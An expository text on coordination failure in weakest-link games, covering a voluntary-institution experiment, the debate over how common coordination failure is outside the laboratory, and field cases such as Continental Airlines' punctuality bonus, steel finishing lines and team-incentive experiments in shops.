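Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025), in *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, let players voluntarily agree on effort in advance, rather than rewarding it afterwards through bargaining. Their groups of eight in Innsbruck played ten rounds of the 1990 game without any institution. In the next ten rounds, about half of the groups could form one. Each player first said whether to join. Volunteers then learned how many others had volunteered and decided whether to confirm, and a single refusal dissolved the institution. Finally, each member proposed an effort, and the lowest proposal applied to all members. Non-members chose their own effort at the same time.

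If all eight players join the institution, proposing 7 carries no risk, because if someone proposes 3, all eight choose 3 and earn 90 points. In the ordinary game, a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 3 would earn 50. Even a partial institution reduces the risk. If seven people join, each of them has to worry about only one independent person instead of seven, and the outsider faces only one collective decision, so the game is much like the two-player version.

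At least two players volunteered in all 90 cases in which a group could form an institution, and they confirmed it in 80. All eight group members belonged in 41 of these. In a riskier version of the game, where anyone above the minimum earned nothing, groups confirmed an institution in 48 of 80 possible cases, and 45 of the 48 included everyone. Members in this version almost always withdrew when they saw that someone had stayed out.

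In the standard game, institutions stopped the decline and significantly raised both average and minimum effort. In the riskier game the gain was not significant, partly because one group without institutions played efficiently for all twenty rounds. The gain in minimum effort becomes significant without that group, but this is weak evidence because the group was excluded after the results were known.

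Even institutions with all eight members fell short of full efficiency. Their average minimum was about 5.6 in the standard game and 5.5 in the riskier one, although proposing 7 could not have hurt anyone. Caparrós and colleagues find that a model in which players make frequent errors fits the data, while theories in which players almost never err predict that everybody joins and chooses 7. Because the lowest proposal wins, one member's mistakenly low proposal lowers the effort of all eight.

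Unlike auctions and contests for places, the rule needs no power to make people join or to shut anyone out. But somebody must make sure that members deliver the agreed effort, which the computer did automatically in Innsbruck. Gradual commitment procedures have the same requirement, but they bind everyone in the group, whereas the institution binds only those who join. One outsider who chooses 1 therefore still reduces the group's minimum to 1.

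## How common coordination failure is outside the laboratory

Experimenters can make groups fail or succeed by changing the rules, so their results do not directly show how often people fail to coordinate in ordinary life. In his 2003 textbook, Camerer nevertheless gave "coordination failure is common" as one of the basic conclusions of this research. Devetag and Ortmann quoted that line at the head of their survey to dispute it. In the 2006 working paper, they concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. In the article published a year later, they concluded only that there are many ways to engineer success, which is consistent with Camerer's claim.

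### The case for each side

Devetag and Ortmann start from the finding that groups do better when people can talk, deal with the same partners repeatedly and see what others choose. Most workplaces offer all of this, but the classic experiments offered little of it. If making a game more like ordinary life generally makes coordination easier, the early failures may reflect the lack of these features. Devetag and Ortmann also give weight to the efficient play in Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio's experiment with changing payoffs. Its design follows an argument by the economist David Kreps, who doubted that one can generalise from people's experience of exactly the same game in exactly the same situation.

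The strongest reason to expect coordination failure outside the laboratory is that the conditions that cause it in experiments also exist there. Brandts and Cooper cite an idea from the 1940s that a country can stay poor because no industry can break even by growing alone, although many would profit by growing together. Thousands of firms cannot watch one another as four employees in an experiment can. Many groups are also new, like the temporary postal workers whom an instruction alone did not help. Remedies that work in one experiment don't always work in another. None of the failed groups in Nottingham recovered when given a leader, and most groups of Swiss army trainees failed to coordinate despite a shared programme.

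Devetag and Ortmann concede that a summary of experiments can hardly settle how common coordination failure is outside the laboratory. Suppose coordination fails in 90% of large groups that cannot talk and in 10% of small groups that can. If a tenth of real groups are of the first kind and the rest are of the second, 18% fail. If the two kinds are equally common, half fail. Experiments can estimate the failure rate for each kind, but not how many real groups are of each kind. Counting published treatments doesn't solve this, because experimenters often choose conditions that make groups fail.

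Real cases are also hard to count directly. An experimenter knows the payoffs and can see when a group has settled for less than it could have had. Outside the laboratory, projects that nobody dared to start leave little trace, as do teams that coordinated without trouble. Researchers have instead looked for workplaces where performance suddenly improved and asked whether the improvement looks like an escape from a bad equilibrium.

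### Continental Airlines

The best-known case is the American airline Continental. Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, studied its promise of monthly bonuses to all 35,000 hourly employees if the whole company met a target. Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2011) report in *Quality Disclosure and Gaming* that Continental had the worst average punctuality ranking of the ten reporting airlines in 1994. From February 1995, it paid each full-time employee $65 for every month in which it came fifth or better in the government's ranking. It paid the bonus in ten of the first twelve months.

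Flights depend on many people doing their jobs on time. According to Brandts and Cooper, Knez and Simester point out that a late departure ties up gates, staff and equipment that other flights need, and may force connecting flights to wait. A company-wide bonus could therefore reassure employees that colleagues in other units would match their efforts.

Knez and Simester's 2001 article, however, is about free riding. One baggage handler has almost no influence on whether an airline ranks in the top five, so a selfish handler would leave the work to others even if sure that everyone else was working hard. Knez and Simester argue that the scheme worked because employees belonged to autonomous groups whose members could monitor one another. In a coordination game, by contrast, players who are confident that the others will work hard do not need to be monitored.

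The same task can produce either coordination failure or free riding, depending on what care costs. Suppose a flight leaves on time only if five teams are all ready, and each team is ready 95% of the time if it takes care and 80% if it does not. Each team gets a bonus for every punctual flight. Taking care raises the chance of a punctual departure by about 12 percentage points if the other four teams take care, but by only about 6 if they are careless. There are two equilibria, and coordination failure is possible, only if care costs a team between about 6% and 12% of the bonus. If care costs more than that, each team prefers to be careless whatever the others do. Yet all five would be better off taking care together as long as it cost less than about 45% of the bonus, because the chance of leaving on time would rise from 33% to 77%. In this example, free riding therefore occurs when care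 costs between about 12% and 45% of the bonus, a range more than five times as wide as the one that allows coordination failure.

Knez and Simester's evidence that the bonus worked comes from comparing airports where workers were eligible for it with airports where they were not, as described in a 2000 working paper of the same title. Forbes and colleagues report that Continental also lengthened the time between flights and replaced or rotated the senior manager at every airport at the same time. Comparing airports removes the effect of any change that helped all of them equally, but it would not remove the effect of new managers if they made more difference where staff could earn a bonus. A plane that leaves one airport late can also be late at the next, so better work at eligible airports probably helped the others too, and the comparison may understate the bonus's effect.

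Some of the improvement was in the punctuality statistics rather than the service. The government counted a flight as late if it arrived at least 15 minutes behind schedule. Forbes and colleagues found that, in the first three years of the scheme, Continental flights that landed on course to be 15 or 16 minutes late took about 13% less time to reach the gate than flights running less than 10 minutes late. They attribute this partly to faster taxiing and partly to misreporting. Because the time was saved after landing, it can hardly explain the fall in departure delays that Knez and Simester found. In simulations, though, speeding up flights selectively in this way could improve an airline's ranking by at least one place.

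Other airlines copied the bonus with less success. TWA's employees earned it in four of the first twelve months, while United's earned it in one and American's and US Airways' in none. United, American and US Airways paid only for first place, or for first or second, in a ranking of 17 to 20 airlines, so hardly any of their employees could have seen the bonus as a realistic reason to start working harder together. Their experience therefore does little to show whether Continental's employees had been stuck in a bad equilibrium or merely lacked an incentive. If punctuality had lasted after the bonus ended, as high effort did in some of the laboratory firms, that would have been a clearer sign of a bad equilibrium.

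### Steel mills

*The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity* (Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi, 1997) compared 36 very similar steel finishing lines owned by 17 companies. These lines treat and coat thin steel sheet for products such as car bodies. Their output depends largely on avoiding unplanned stoppages, so one careless worker can undo much of what the others achieve. Brandts and Cooper cite the study, along with the Continental case, as a reason to study coordination failure in firms.

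Production lines that combined incentive pay, teams, flexible jobs, training and job security were substantially more productive than traditionally managed ones. In a 1995 working paper based on visits to 26 plants, Ichniowski and colleagues add that adopting a single practice alone had no effect. This resembles a minimum-effort game, except that a plant's managers choose all of its work practices. Changing everything at once may be expensive, but managers don't have to guess what someone else will decide about training when they decide about pay. Strategic uncertainty enters only through the employees, who may doubt that managers or colleagues will go along with the new system. The study measured work practices and productivity, but not what employees expected of one another.

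If the complete system was so much better, it is puzzling that many lines did without it. Ichniowski and Shaw (1995) argue that the lines were similar enough to gain about equally from the new practices, so some must have faced greater obstacles to adopting them. These obstacles include finding out what the practices do and overcoming the resistance of managers and workers with long experience of the old ones. The youngest plants were considerably more likely to have the new practices. Ichniowski and Shaw (2009) report in *Insider Econometrics* that the only older lines that adopted them had shut down and restarted under new owners.

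That pattern would be expected if a long history of low expectations kept plants in a bad equilibrium and a restart cleared those expectations. Ordinary costs of change explain it equally well, and new owners may also have bought the lines with the best prospects or brought in different people. If switching costs more than it gains, keeping the old practices is sensible. But a public signal might be enough to get people to switch if everyone would gain from it and nobody trusts the others to do it.

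In another part of the steel industry, an outsider could easily mistake a sensible choice for a failure. Boning, Ichniowski and Shaw, in *Opportunity Counts*, studied rolling lines in minimills, which melt scrap and make steel bars. Adding problem-solving teams to group incentive pay raised output by an average of more than 3,000 tons a year. Over about five years, the share of lines with such teams rose from about a tenth to about a half. The lines without teams had similar machinery and workers. But the 2009 review reports that all of the lines making the most complex products had adopted teams, compared with 23% of those making the simplest, and that teams raised productivity by less on the simple lines, so many of the lines without teams had little to gain from them.

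### Experiments in real workplaces

Airlines and steel companies chose when to change their practices, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the change from the reasons for making it. Guido Friebel and co-authors avoided this problem in *Team incentives and performance* by randomly selecting sales teams in a retail chain of 193 shops to receive a team bonus. Sales and the number of customers served both rose by 3%, and each dollar of bonus brought in $2.10 of profit. After the company extended the bonus to all its shops, the others caught up.

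Friebel and co-authors conclude that complementarities between team members' efforts mattered, and that peer pressure did little to overcome free riding. This differs from Knez and Simester's explanation of Continental's success, though a shop's sales team and an airline's ground crew may work differently. The 3% gain in sales is also modest next to the turnaround game, where a higher bonus at least doubled effort. It looks more like an ordinary response to better pay than a recovery from coordination failure, but sales are a much blunter measure than the effort levels that laboratory subjects choose, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

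Two other projects used weakest-link rewards outside the usual student laboratory. In *Knowledge acquisition or incentive to foster coordination?*, Lefebvre and Martin-Bonnel de Longchamp (2022) worked with craftsmen who renovate buildings. They compared individual pay with pay that depended on the worst performance in a group of three, and tested the effect of training. They started from the premise that craftsmen without a project coordinator often fail to coordinate their tasks, and that the finished buildings perform worse as a result. Such claims about frequency in a particular trade are rare, but this one may describe miscoordination more than an equilibrium of low effort. *The Impact of Team Incentives on Performance in Graduate School* (2022) reports two pilot trials with more than 250 students in a mathematics class, some of whom earned rewards based on the weakest member of their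 study group. Because both projects introduced the weakest-link reward themselves, they can test its effects but can't show how many existing jobs already have that structure.

### What laboratory games leave out

The most familiar objection to the experiments is that the sums are small, and researchers have partly tested it. Gärtner and colleagues found no effect of raising the stakes fivefold, though even then a player in Copenhagen could earn at most about 81 cents a round. The finding makes it less likely that subjects fail to coordinate because they don't care about the money, but it gives little guidance about a bank run, where people may lose their savings.

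Researchers have also tested many kinds of people. Professional managers revived failed firms faster than students did, and groups playing the same game succeeded far more often in Barcelona than in Frankfurt. In Copenhagen, Danish subjects started with higher effort than others, as in an earlier study, but groups with more Danes did not coordinate better in the end. The evidence on who plays is substantial, but it does not provide a rule for predicting which groups will succeed.

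Differences in payoffs within a group have received less attention. Most of the experiments gave all players the same payoffs, with exceptions such as the unequal bonuses inspired by Winter's theory. In a real team, high effort may be much harder for one member than for the rest. If the effort outweighs the benefit to that member, high effort by everyone is not an equilibrium, even if the members trust one another. The team would then need to compensate that member or change the job.

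Laboratory subjects also know what they would gain by coordinating. Steel managers had to find out whether new work practices were profitable, and their employees may have been less ready to believe the answer. A group can therefore keep its old practices because its members doubt the reward, even if they trust one another. Devetag and Ortmann suspected that large payoff tables confuse subjects, but the later experiment at Brown found that going from two actions to five hardly changed behaviour. Subjects in that experiment still had a payoff table, so the result doesn't show how people act without one.

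The histories of failure in the laboratory are artificial too. In Copenhagen, sixty rounds took about fifteen minutes. Brandts and Cooper found some sign that firms recovered less well after twenty bad rounds than after ten, and the older steel lines show a similar pattern, but neither comes close to testing how years of disappointment affect a group. Real histories may also help groups coordinate, since colleagues who have failed at one task have usually succeeded together at others.

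The hardest objection to answer is that experimenters rarely take their parameters from real workplaces. Devetag and Ortmann note that macroeconomists routinely calibrate their models with real data but microeconomists almost never do. Even the experiment on Russian telephone licences took its payoffs from Texas. Brandts and Cooper say they deliberately studied a worst case, in which output depends on the lowest effort and the manager sees only that, and they presume that many organisations face easier problems. A remedy that works in their game may well work in an easier one, but the failure rate in a worst case does not show how often groups fail elsewhere.

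Continental's bonus shows how much the choice of model matters. If the whole airline had been playing one minimum-effort game, the 1/*n* rule would favour high effort only if that effort cost each employee less than a 35,000th of the reward, or about a fifth of a cent a month. The rule underpredicted effort in the turnaround game, but hardly by enough to explain why a $65 bonus worked in a group that large. Much more plausibly, employees depended mainly on the few dozen people who handled the same flights, and a careless crew in one city delayed only a minority of the airline's departures.
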